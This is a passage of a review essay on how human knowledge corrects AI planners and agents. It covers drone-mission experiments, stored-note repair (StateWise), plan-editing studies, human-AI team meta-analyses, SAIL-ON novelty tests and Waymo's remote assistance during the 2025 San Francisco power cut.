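Suppose such an agent directs the drones in the fog task. It probably learned in training that fog spoils photographs. Its context, meaning the text it receives for the current task, may not mention fog over cell (4,2). Its notes from earlier tasks, if it keeps any, may still list yesterday's fog. A gap or error in its training, context or notes can send a drone to the wrong cell, and the plan alone doesn't show which one was responsible.

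A more capable model may close the first gap without human help. But even a very capable model can't learn today's weather in a particular map cell from training, so a person or a sensor has to supply it.

In Singh and colleagues' drone experiment, the intelligence update supplied the local fact, and participants added mostly general knowledge, such as that a photograph from a clear cell nearby would be better. The 2021 planner couldn't read the update, but a current language model can and would probably draw the same conclusion as the participants, so only the update still matters as a contribution.

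A correction to an agent can go in several places, and each has its own weakness.

| Where the correction goes | How long it lasts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | While the text stays in the context | The agent overlooks it or applies it to the wrong tasks. |
| Plan | One task | The agent departs from the plan, or later steps no longer fit. |
| External checker | Until someone removes the rule | The checker misreads the rule or the plan. |
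| Stored notes | Until someone updates them | The note goes out of date, or the agent doesn't retrieve it. |

A classical planner always applies an edit to its model, but a language model may not follow an edit to its instructions. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tested coding agents with altered versions of a standard plan, whose phases include reproducing a bug, patching it and validating the patch. Agents that received no plan still showed traces of these phases, so deleting a step from the instructions does not necessarily stop an agent from performing it. When the plan left out the reproduction step, some agents fixed bugs they had not fixed under the standard plan, mainly because they had been unable to write a good reproduction test when told to.

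Even an agent that follows a supplied plan may not do better. In one group of retail tasks in *The Default Trap* (2026), the plan almost completely determined which information the agent looked up first. Yet the agent succeeded on 80.0% of tasks with no plan, and on 77.8% and 75.6% with two different plans. Across nine groups of tasks and models, supplying a plan changed the success rate by between −19.4 and +8.3 percentage points.

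### Repairing stored notes

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent's notes are wrong. In one example, a coding agent has a note that a branch, one line of a project's history, is unprotected, but the project has since protected it. The agent proposes to overwrite the shared history with a force push, which the project now forbids. Blocking the push doesn't correct the note, which stays in memory and can cause the same mistake in the next task.

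StateWise steps in before any action that would change something outside the agent:

1. It removes or changes one note at a time and has the model plan again. If the proposed action changes, the note matters to the decision.
2. It checks whether each such note is still true. It looks up facts that a program can observe, such as the branch's current settings, and asks the developer only about what they intend.
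3. It corrects the stored note and records the evidence and where the correction applies, such as one branch of one project.
4. The model plans again with the corrected note, and a separate check compares the new action with the verified facts and the safety rules.

In symbols, let P(T, S) be the action that the model proposes for task T when it has the notes S. Let Iᵣ(S) be the same notes with only note r removed or changed. Note r matters to the decision if

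P(T, Iᵣ(S)) ≠ P(T, S)

This test finds influential notes but doesn't show whether they are false, so the second step is necessary. The test also saves the developer from reviewing notes that make no difference.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol as the planning model on 150 coding cases. The agent should act in 125 of them and stop in the other 25.

| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Cases with an unsafe action |
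|---|---|---|
| The note is correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| The note is wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| The note is deleted | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| The note is wrong, and StateWise repairs it | 93.3% | 0% |

Deleting the incorrect note made the agent safer but hardly more useful, because the agent still needed the information. Similarly, having someone approve or reject each action prevented every unsafe action, but only 36.0% of outcomes were correct, or 40.7% when the agent explained its reasons. A rejection rules out an action but doesn't give the agent the fact it needs to find a better one. In the same comparison, StateWise got 88.7% of outcomes correct.

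StateWise scored higher than the agent with a correct note, so it must also have prevented some failures unrelated to the wrong note.

Peng and colleagues then ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing the conversation and the workspace between tasks but keeping the notes. After StateWise repaired the note in the first task, the agent completed 92.7% of the later tasks correctly and safely, compared with 1.0% when the wrong note was left in place. Recording where each correction applies also improved results. When the researchers removed the component that ties evidence to a particular note and its scope, correct outcomes in the main experiment fell by 27.3 points.

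The setup made these cases easier to repair. Each had one faulty note, a program simulated the developer's answers, and someone had already specified which facts the system could check and how. StateWise can replace "unprotected" with "protected", but the experiment doesn't show that it could discover a kind of fact that nobody had thought to record.

### When people edit the agent's plan

The most familiar way to correct an agent is to read its plan and change it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. Everyone did the same six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

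The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. The second score in the last column comes from people who could also step in during execution.

| Task | Original plan | Average after people could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 |
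| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 |

Editing improved one of the three flawed plans, made no significant difference to another and made the third worse. It made all three good plans worse, but a plan that already scores 5 can't improve, so the flawed plans are a fairer test. People often didn't notice the flaws. Among those who couldn't edit, between 3% and 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task and group.

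Stepping in during execution helped more on the Japan trip task. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and the share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could correct its actions. The mistake was easier to see during execution because a specific itinerary was on the screen. Across all six tasks, though, people who could edit the plan and correct the actions got 56% of results right, against 54% for the agent alone, and the difference was not significant.

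The experiment tested proofreading more than human knowledge. The currency plan was flawed because it put two transactions in one step, and the software could carry out only one action per step. No participant knew anything about the bank or the repair company that the agent didn't. An operator with a report of fog that the agent lacks is much better placed to correct a plan, so these results don't show that such an operator would make the plan worse.

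### Correcting a plan in conversation

Later systems let people describe a change and have the model make it. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AMBIPOM, which displays a plan as a graph of steps with arrows showing which results each step needs. A user can edit the graph by hand or comment on the whole plan or only on selected steps. The model can also split a step or merge several.

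Thirteen people from an industry research lab each corrected eight plans, four with AMBIPOM and four with a simpler version that allowed only manual edits and comments on the whole plan. They reached the right answer 63% of the time with AMBIPOM and 71% with the simpler version. With so few people the difference may be chance, but the extra features didn't produce the better plans the researchers had predicted. Participants did find editing less demanding with AMBIPOM. The study didn't test the model fixing the plans alone, so it can't show whether the people's help was needed.

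Participants also checked less carefully as the session went on, inspecting intermediate results at first but later accepting answers that looked plausible. Some were wary of commenting on the whole plan because the model might rewrite parts that were already right, a risk one participant compared to "rolling a dice".

A separate benchmark suggests that a language model can rewrite a whole plan while changing few of the steps that didn't need fixing. The researchers took 200 correct plans, broke them in 1,150 ways and gave a model a written description of each fix. When the model could rewrite the whole plan, it left an average of at least 97% of the other steps unchanged for every type of fix. When it saw only the selected steps, the rest stayed unchanged, but the repaired plans often didn't work. On the arithmetic problems, where the researchers ran the repaired plans, rewriting the whole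 plan gave the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 54.5% for rewriting only the selected steps.

The narrow method did slightly better at rewording one step (90% against 86%) but much worse at adding a missing step (12.8% against 86%), because other steps have to use the new step's result. Correcting a drone's route is more like adding a step. If the drone photographs its target from (4,1) instead of (4,2), the next leg has to start from (4,1) too.

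Much of this work may soon be unnecessary. Given the same 200 questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 51 faulty plans, plus 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-5-mini, a newer small model, wrote five faulty plans and no unreadable ones. Most of the faults were wrong links between steps or mismatched variables, which a better model can avoid without knowing anything new about the world. As these errors become rare, a reviewer with only general knowledge will find less to correct and have more chances to spoil a good plan.

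### Rules that a separate program checks

A person can also state a rule and leave the checking to another program. U-Define, a system from Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), lets users write rules in ordinary language and mark each one as hard or soft. For a family holiday, a hard rule might be that children wear flotation devices in the water, and a soft one that the pace should be relaxed. A language model writes three plans. For the hard rules, language models translate the rules and plans into formal notation. A model checker, which tests every state a system can reach, then looks for violations. For the soft rules, another language model gives each plan one to five stars and an explanation.

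Unlike a PDDL 3 planner, U-Define checks hard rules only after the model has written the plans. It lists the plans with the fewest violations first, so a user can still end up with one that breaks a hard rule.

Twelve people each used four versions of the system to plan a holiday, a wedding or a dinner party. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than the version with no rules, and needed fewer attempts to fix their constraints. They also rated it above the version with only hard rules, in which each check took about three minutes and people explored little. Their ratings of the full version and the version with only soft rules did not differ significantly, although they again needed fewer fixes with the full version. These results are users' opinions and counts of their edits. Nobody independently scored the plans, so the study doesn't establish that hard rules made the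 plans better.

The model checker's reliability depends on the accuracy of the translations it receives. Lee and colleagues compared 36 translated rules with their own versions and found an average similarity of 83%, measured by how many characters they would have to change. Many differences were harmless variations in naming, but some changed the meaning. "At least one snack must be given to the cook during the cooking process" became a rule that someone must provide a snack at some time. One translated plan recorded dicing tomatoes as mixing. Six participants complained about hard rules that the system had misread or failed to check, and they minded these failures much more than a missed preference. One of them pointed out that the system had also given five stars to a plan that broke hard rules.

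Six professionals, including a construction superintendent and a grants accountant, then used U-Define on their own planning tasks. They relied mainly on hard rules, such as budgets, deadlines and regulations, and often left the soft rules blank. The hard rules were local facts about a workplace that a general model is unlikely to know, and the professionals could state them immediately.

### When people don't know their own rules

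Preferences are harder to state. A traveller may ask for restaurants rated at least 3.8 and still be happy with a 3.4 if the meals are much cheaper, without realising this until a cheap one comes up. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could discover such trade-offs before planning. A trade-off has the form

c₁ ∨ (c₁⁻ ∧ c₂)

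where c₁ is the original condition, c₁⁻ is a looser version and c₂ is the compensation. For example, a restaurant must have a rating of at least 3.8, or of at least 3.3 if meals average under $30.

The users in the experiment were simulated. Each had a hidden formula that scored every possible plan, and accepted a plan if it met one fixed requirement and scored at most 0.05 below the best plan that the original request allowed. This let the researchers calculate exactly which plans a user would accept. To check the simulation, they asked 20 people to choose between pairs of plans on behalf of a described traveller. The majority choice matched the simulated user's in 11 of 12 scenarios, and the vote was tied in the other. Individual choices matched the simulated user's 76% of the time.

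On 88 travel problems, a planner that followed the original request found an acceptable plan 12% of the time. Adding the one correct trade-off raised this to 55%. Ignoring all of the traveller's stated preferences did not help, and the planner succeeded only 8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, four ways to find out what the user would accept. When it consulted the user, it could receive up to ten pieces of feedback, each an answer or a judgment of a plan. F1 here measures how well the revised request matches the full set of acceptable plans, from 0 to 100.

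| Method | F1 | Acceptable plan found |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about preferences | 5.3 | 22% |
| Revise without consulting the user | 3.5 | 19% |
| Show one plan that the request excludes | 15.0 | 35% |
| Show a pair of plans to test a trade-off | 12.3 | 26% |

Showing plans worked better than asking questions, and most of the benefit came from the first few reactions. But showing single plans also led the agent to loosen the request too far, because a correction about one restaurant can be wrong for the others. The agent allowed nearly as many acceptable plans as the correct trade-off did, along with many more that the user would reject.

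An operator could use the same method to set the penalty for a foggy photograph. The agent could show the operator a short route through the fog and a longer one around it, instead of asking what a clear picture is worth. The operator's choice would reveal how many extra actions a clear picture is worth, but not where the fog is. The simulated users had fixed preferences and judged every plan exactly, whereas a tired operator might give different answers to the same question.

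### Whether people are better at noticing the unusual

Singh and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people are "far superior" at recognising unusual situations. This is true almost by definition when the planner's model has no variable for the unusual condition, such as fog. Language models can at least represent fog, so it is an open question whether people are also far superior to planners built on them.

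Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use a coding agent on a task that a large software company had given to job applicants. The participants had 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave. The data didn't record who had left, and the written task said so. Without human correction, the agent tends to invent this information from the same columns it then uses for prediction, so the program's apparent accuracy of over 90% is meaningless. Fifteen participants handed in a trained program, and 11 of those programs had this flaw.

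People who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid work. People with more data-science experience questioned the agent's assumptions more often and finished less as a result. The time limit probably made the results worse, since the original applicants had several days. Still, most people who produced a program missed a problem that the task description pointed out.

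Agents can also keep using old information after evidence has contradicted it. Peng and colleagues found 40 apparent cases of this in 100 real coding sessions. In their experiment with wrong notes, they also tried telling the agent to inspect its surroundings and update what it knew. It did so in only 105 of 150 cases, and 42% of all outcomes were correct.

These studies suggest that a person's advantage depends on having seen something the agent hasn't, or on knowing the subject well enough to doubt a plausible result. A dispatcher who has just driven through the valley can report the flood, but may notice no more than the agent did when checking a long plan at the end of a shift. The studies can't settle whether people or current models notice more unusual situations, because none of them gave both the same situations and counted how many each noticed.

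## Experiments on whether human knowledge makes plans more resilient

The drone experiment by Singh and colleagues is the most direct test of whether people can make a planner's plans more resilient. Its 24 participants came from backgrounds such as defence science and government, and more than half had a qualification in computer science. After a training task, each participant corrected the plans for six surveillance missions, usually taking 30 to 40 minutes in all.

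In every mission, the drones had to photograph all the targets and visit every asset, and some missions also required them to deliver pallets. Each mission had its own "operator preferences", such as identifying certain targets before others. After reading the intelligence update, participants gave a better plan and a statement in ordinary language, which the researchers encoded as preferences for the planner.

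The researchers scored the plans with the augmented model, which gave 20 points for each goal or preference achieved and 10 for each preferred order kept, and subtracted 1 point per action. In the table, the corrected score is the average over the 24 participants, and the last column shows the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that they achieved.

| Mission and update | Baseline | Corrected | Best possible | Gap closed |
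|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fog covers part of the map | 72 | 80.9 | 83 | 81% |
| 2. One target is friendly, and another is hostile and has missiles | 65 | 70.7 | 87 | 26% |
| 3. Headwinds will slow one drone | 76 | 85.8 | 92 | 61% |
| 4. One drone is out of service, and one target is friendly | 63 | 67.3 | 68 | 86% |
| 5. Two drones are low on fuel | 53 | 58.7 | 70 | 34% |
| 6. The location of a resource for delivery is uncertain | 70 | 76.9 | 80 | 69% |

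The average improvement over the baseline was 10.2%. Of the 144 corrections, 135 produced a better plan. Only one of the other nine produced a worse plan, and the participant who made that correction had misunderstood the update.

Averaged over the six missions, the baseline scored 66.5, the corrected plans 73.4 and the best plans 80, so participants recovered about half of what the planner had lost. This share is easier to interpret than the improvement as a percentage of the baseline, which would shrink if every mission included a few more easy points. Participants did worst on missions 2 and 5, where they had to weigh the danger from missiles or the chance of running out of fuel. Singh and colleagues had not told them the rewards in the scoring model, so they couldn't calculate how much risk was worth taking.

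Replanning took 55 seconds on average, compared with 0.57 seconds for the baseline. Nearly all of the increase came from mission 3, and the other five missions averaged 2.7 seconds. Neither replanning time nor the time spent encoding the answers reduced the score, although a drone in flight may not be able to wait minutes for a new plan.

Participants gave 112 statements about properties of the plan and 32 direct commands, and they used properties more often in the later missions. The planner's new plans also differed more from the participants' own plans in the last three missions (6.5 actions on average) than in the first three (5.5). Singh and colleagues link the two trends and warn that unexpected plans could reduce operators' trust. The evidence for that link is weak because the missions themselves differed, and a direct comparison of properties with commands found no significant difference.

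### Where the gain came from

The results show that people who know what a planner has missed can usually say something that leads to a better plan. The experiments didn't test whether people would notice the gap themselves, because the update described it. In the fog mission, participants only had to see that the route put a drone in one of the cells the update listed.

The researchers gave the update to no other method, so the planner may not have needed a person. In mission 4, where participants closed most of the gap, someone could have deleted the broken drone and the friendly target's photograph from the problem file. For the fog, a short program could have penalised photographs from the listed cells. The researchers had a solver that found the best possible plans, but it also had access to every reward and probability in the scoring model, so it would not be a fair comparison for the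 participants.

Some of the gain may also have come from the operator preferences. The researchers asked participants to satisfy them, and the scoring model gave higher scores to plans that did. Singh and colleagues say that the baseline plan met the baseline objectives, but they don't say whether the baseline planner received the preferences. If it didn't, participants could have raised the score just by passing them on. Keeping one preferred order was worth 10 points, more than the average gain of 6.9.

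Participants might have improved some plans without using the update, since straightening out an inefficient drone route would have gained points whether or not there was fog. Singh and colleagues don't report whether the baseline plans were the best possible in the planner's own model. Their planner, LPRPG-P, can produce plans that are much worse than the best. On one problem in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the best plan it found in 30 minutes had a cost of 53, when the optimum was 41.

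The participants' own plans scored 73.7 on average, and the plans that the planner made from their statements scored 73.4. The similar scores support Singh and colleagues' claim that temporal logic can express what people know, but they also mean that an operator could have done as well by editing the plan directly, at least on missions small enough to plan by hand.

Every baseline plan had room for improvement, and every update was true and relevant, so the experiment can't show how often people would make a good plan worse, as they did with all three good plans in He and colleagues' test of plan editing. The statistical tests suggest that another 24 people would also improve these six plans, but six missions written by the researchers are too few to show what would happen on missions in general.

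### Advice for a planner with a complete model

In Kim and colleagues' earlier experiment, which inspired the design of the drone study, 36 participants, mostly students, each solved two benchmark problems, one about flying passengers between cities and one about observing space with satellites. A third of the participants had problems with only true-or-false facts, a third had problems with quantities such as fuel, and a third had problems in which actions also took time.

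Participants had 30 minutes per problem to devise high-level strategies and write a plan. They spent about six minutes on the strategies and 12 on the plan. Two experimenters then encoded the strategies as preferences, and the planner had 30 minutes of computing time to use them. The table shows average costs, with an asterisk marking each statistically significant reduction.

| Problem | Planner alone | Planner with strategies | People alone | Reported saving from strategies |
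|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, facts only | 53 | 52.1 | 44.7 | 1.7% |
| Flights, with quantities | 18,210 | 15,840 | 7,869 | 13.0%* |
| Flights, with durations | 806 | 707 | 656 | 11.5%* |
| Satellites, facts only | 43 | 44.1 | 47.5 | −2.5% |
| Satellites, with quantities | 199.8 | 168 | 157.8 | 15.9%* |
| Satellites, with durations | 51 | 46 | 40.3 | 9.8%* |

Kim and colleagues report an average improvement of 12.6%, which matches the average of the four significant results. The average over all six problems is 8.2%. Even that average covers only the 53 of 72 strategies that the experimenters managed to encode. The other 19 were too vague, such as "pass by any bottlenecks". If those had brought no improvement, the average would be about 6%.

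On the satellite problem with only facts, the planner had already found an optimal plan, so advice could only leave the cost unchanged or raise it. Four of the ten strategies left it at 43. The others raised the average to 44.1, which was not a significant difference. Kim and colleagues also made up some impossible strategies, and the planner rejected them, which it could do because the strategies were soft constraints.

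This experiment tested whether people can guide a search, not whether they can make a plan resilient. The planner's model was complete, and the researchers used it to calculate the costs, so the planner could have found every improvement without help if it had searched well enough. It hadn't done so after 30 minutes, and runs of 60 and 120 minutes gave similar results. Advice such as visiting each city at most once directed it towards better plans.

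A planner can check this kind of advice because a good hint improves the plan's score in the planner's own model. The drone planner can't check a correction for fog this way, because the detour only loses points in its model.

Fifteen strategies in the experiment needed new state variables. If these variables had not been added to the model, the planner could have used only 38 of the original 72 strategies, just over half. The strategies came from people working with a complete model, so an operator dealing with an unforeseen event is likely to need new variables at least as often.

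Singh and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty by accepting only preferences about the drones, which the model already had terms for, and not statements about the environment. Designers could prepare some general-purpose variables in advance, such as counters for each action.

On all six problems in Kim and colleagues' table, the planner given people's strategies did worse on average than the better of the planner alone and the people alone. Strategies did take people less time to produce than full plans, and six of the 72 full plans were invalid. But on the flight problem with quantities, the plans made from strategies cost twice as much as people's own plans, so the planner was not using much of what people knew.

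### When nobody points out the gap

An older experiment came closer to testing whether people notice a planner's blind spot. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change the routes of flights already in the air. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. Each used one of three versions of a planning tool:

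- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes, and the computer worked out details such as fuel use and arrival time.
- In the constraints version, they could also ask for the shortest route within chosen limits on turbulence and rain.
- In the automatic version, they had both of these tools, and the computer suggested a route at the start.

In one case, thunderstorms lay between Cheyenne and San Antonio. The planner treated the weather forecast as certain, so the automatic version suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could grow and merge. Nobody warned the pilots about this flaw. Four of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion chose the eastern route, as did three of the ten with the constraints version and one of the ten with the sketching version.

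In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues say that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That is a strong claim to base on a difference of three pilots (four of ten versus one of ten). A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The pilots' reasons are more informative than the totals. Those who saw the computer's suggestion didn't accept it blindly, and nine of the ten worked out more than one kind of route in detail. Several rejected a western route because of moderate turbulence near the end, then went back to the computer's suggestion without examining the storms beside it as closely. One said afterwards that the western route would have been better.

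In another case, the planner was right and its suggestion helped. A route north of a storm had tailwinds, and a route south of it had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. All ten pilots who had the northern route automatically suggested to them took it. Hiding the planner's suggestion until people have made a plan may therefore help them catch its errors, but it also makes them miss some of its good advice.

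*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes how the researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* reports on both groups and concludes that an early suggestion from the computer can strongly influence people towards a poor decision when the computer's model is inadequate. In the drone study, Singh and colleagues showed every participant the baseline plan before asking for a new one, so their results can't show whether seeing the baseline made people's plans worse.

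### Evidence from other human-AI teams

Most research on people working with AI concerns tasks such as classifying images or answering questions, not correcting planners, but it is useful here because it includes comparisons that the planning experiments lack. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

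Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

The combination of a person and an AI beat either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate and the combination reached 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people reached 81% and the combination 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

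In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers updated their analysis for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies, which gave 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but that finding is exploratory because the studies with a division of labour may have differed in other ways. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand.

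These averages don't predict what will happen when an operator has a fact that the planner lacks. In most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis, a person and an AI each made a complete decision about the same case, and the person had the final say. The analysis also left out tasks that neither people nor AI could do alone. Directing a large team of drones through unexpected fog may be such a task, because the planner doesn't know about the fog and the operator can't work out all the routes.

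*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a benefit in that situation. A team that combined its evidence perfectly would be at least as accurate as either member alone, and more accurate than both unless the AI's evidence already included everything the person knew. An operator who knows about fog has evidence that a planner with no information about fog lacks.

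People may not combine the evidence well, though. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's using fixed weights, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. An operator with this habit would change the planner's routes too much on ordinary days and too little on foggy ones.

Delivery drivers are a real-world example of people departing from computed plans. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) compared couriers' routes for 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai with the fastest routes the researchers could compute. The couriers' routes were predicted to take 91% longer on average (median 54%). Couriers tended to choose the nearest next stop even when that made the whole route slower. Their actual travel times were also longer than predicted, which suggests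 that they didn't have better information about traffic.

This is a reason not to assume that every human change reflects local knowledge. But Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul don't know what guidance the couriers saw, so many of the couriers may not have been overruling anything. The comparison also counts only travel time, so a worthwhile detour could look inefficient. The researchers point out that a courier may avoid a school street in the morning or wait to visit an office until someone is there.

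Other studies have found gains from combining people and AI. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different mistakes. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o did better than the model alone, and that its help raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

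It is less clear whether such gains last when conditions change, which is when resilience matters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues that used examples unlike those the AI had learned from. On three tasks, people working with the AI did no better than the AI alone. However, judging an unusual example differs from supplying a fact the AI lacks, because the person may know no more about the example than the AI does.

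*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studied forecasts by people and AI models. It trained a method for combining them on some topics, then tested the method on a topic left out of the training. The relationship between the two sets of forecasts could change in ways that were hard to anticipate. An operator's track record on ordinary missions may therefore be a poor guide to how much weight to give that operator in an emergency.

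### Tests with hidden surprises

The researchers in the drone study knew the facts missing from the planner, since they wrote the updates, encoded the corrections and built the scoring model. A stricter test would keep the surprises secret from everyone who builds or operates the system. SAIL-ON, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, did this for AI agents working without human help. *NovPhy* (2023) explains that the programme defined novelty as a situation that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world.

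*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes how the programme tested agents with board games. The evaluators first measure an agent's normal win rate over a number of ordinary games. The game then changes, and they measure how far the win rate rises or falls. The agent's developers don't know what the change will be or when it will come. The agent must also signal when it is confident that something has changed, so the evaluators can measure detection separately from performance.

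*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how an agent that used planning to play Monopoly performed when the game changed. The agent won 76% of its games when nothing changed. With the hardest changes in one category, its detection score was 48%, but its win rate fell to 29%. With the hardest changes in another category, its detection score was only 32%, yet it won 82% of its games. Noticing a change and coping with it are therefore separate abilities, and an experiment on human help should measure both.

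### The missing comparison

A better experiment would give several groups the same missions, the same operator preferences and the same time limit. The clock would keep running while people read, while software translated their words and while the planner searched. Some groups would receive the update and others would not:

| Group | Receives the update? | How the plan changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | No | It doesn't |
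| People without the update | No | They look for improvements and tell the planner |
| Language model | Yes | It writes constraints, and the planner replans |
| People editing by hand | Yes | They change the plan directly |
| People using the planner | Yes | They state constraints, check the new plan and revise them |

Comparing these groups would separate explanations that Singh and colleagues' results do not distinguish. If people without the update also beat the planner alone, they must be correcting poor searches or using general knowledge. The language model's gain over the planner alone would show how much the update helps without a person. Any advantage that people using the planner have over the language model would show what a person adds, and any advantage they have over people who edit by hand would show what replanning adds.

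Suppose the planner alone scored 66, people without the update scored 68, a language model with the update scored 73, and people with both the planner and the update scored 74. The last group would have gained 8 points over the planner alone, slightly more than the participants in the drone study gained. But people without the update would have gained 2 points, and the language model would have gained 7 without a person. An employer deciding whether to pay an operator would care most about the 1-point difference between the last group and the language model.

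In some missions, the original plan should still be the best one, and in others the update should be false or out of date. These missions would show how much harm people do when they correct a plan that doesn't need it. In other missions, nobody should receive an update, and the only sign of trouble should be something like a spoiled photograph or an odd sensor reading. Participants and programs would both have to report when the model seemed wrong. As in SAIL-ON, a separate team should choose the surprises and keep them secret until the test.

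Six missions would not be enough. If the difference between people and the language model varies across missions with a standard deviation of 5 points, the experiment would need about (2.8 × 5 / 2)² = 49 missions to have an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 2 points at the 5% significance level. Each participant could do a few missions in random order, so that practice and fatigue would not favour any one kind. Half of each group could see the planner's route at the start, and the other half only after sketching their own. This would test on a larger scale whether an early suggestion makes a gap harder to notice.

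## Human help to robotaxis and a Mars rover

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, employs people to advise its cars on the road, so the cars get run-time knowledge from people every day. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo's own reports and recall filings, so more is known about the failures than about the routine cases where the help worked.

### What remote staff can do

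When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, such as an odd arrangement of cones, it can send a question to a remote agent. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that the agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent can correct the car's information by telling it which lane the cones close, ask it to use a particular lane or, in the most complex situations, edit its plan by proposing a path.

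The car still does the driving. It keeps using its sensors while it waits for an answer, so it may move on if the obstacle clears first. It can also reject the advice, or stop if it calculates that stopping is safest. If it can't continue, Waymo tells passengers that roadside staff will reach them "within a few minutes" and take the driver's seat.

In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The agents respond when a car sends a request and don't monitor the cars continuously, so the arrangement mainly covers gaps the car can detect.

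Waymo reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. These figures exclude the time an agent takes to look at the scene and decide. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 9 metres while a signal goes to an American centre and back. If the agent needs ten seconds to answer, the car travels another 290 metres.

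Emergency workers can also start the exchange. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes state rules under which companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds. Officials can order a company to have its cars leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Such an order works like a temporary hard constraint on the whole fleet, and it applies even if no car has detected a problem.

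Sometimes a person at the scene has to drive the robotaxi. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes one such case in Austin. A police officer got into the car after about 30 seconds, then took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive to a nearby parking garage while talking to Waymo. Waymo says the whole episode took under three minutes. That is quick when the car has already stopped, but far too slow to keep a moving car from entering a closed lane.

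### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars that stopped and failed to cross intersections. Some stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally asks a person to confirm the choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some of the late replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

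The cars detected that something was unusual and requested human help, but for some of them the answer came too late. Each car treated its dark traffic signal as a separate problem because it had no information about the power outage across a third of the city, which would have explained nearly all the dark signals. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages, which in planning terms adds a state variable.

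Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The company kept them as its fleet grew, after the original reason for them had passed.

### How many operators a fleet needs

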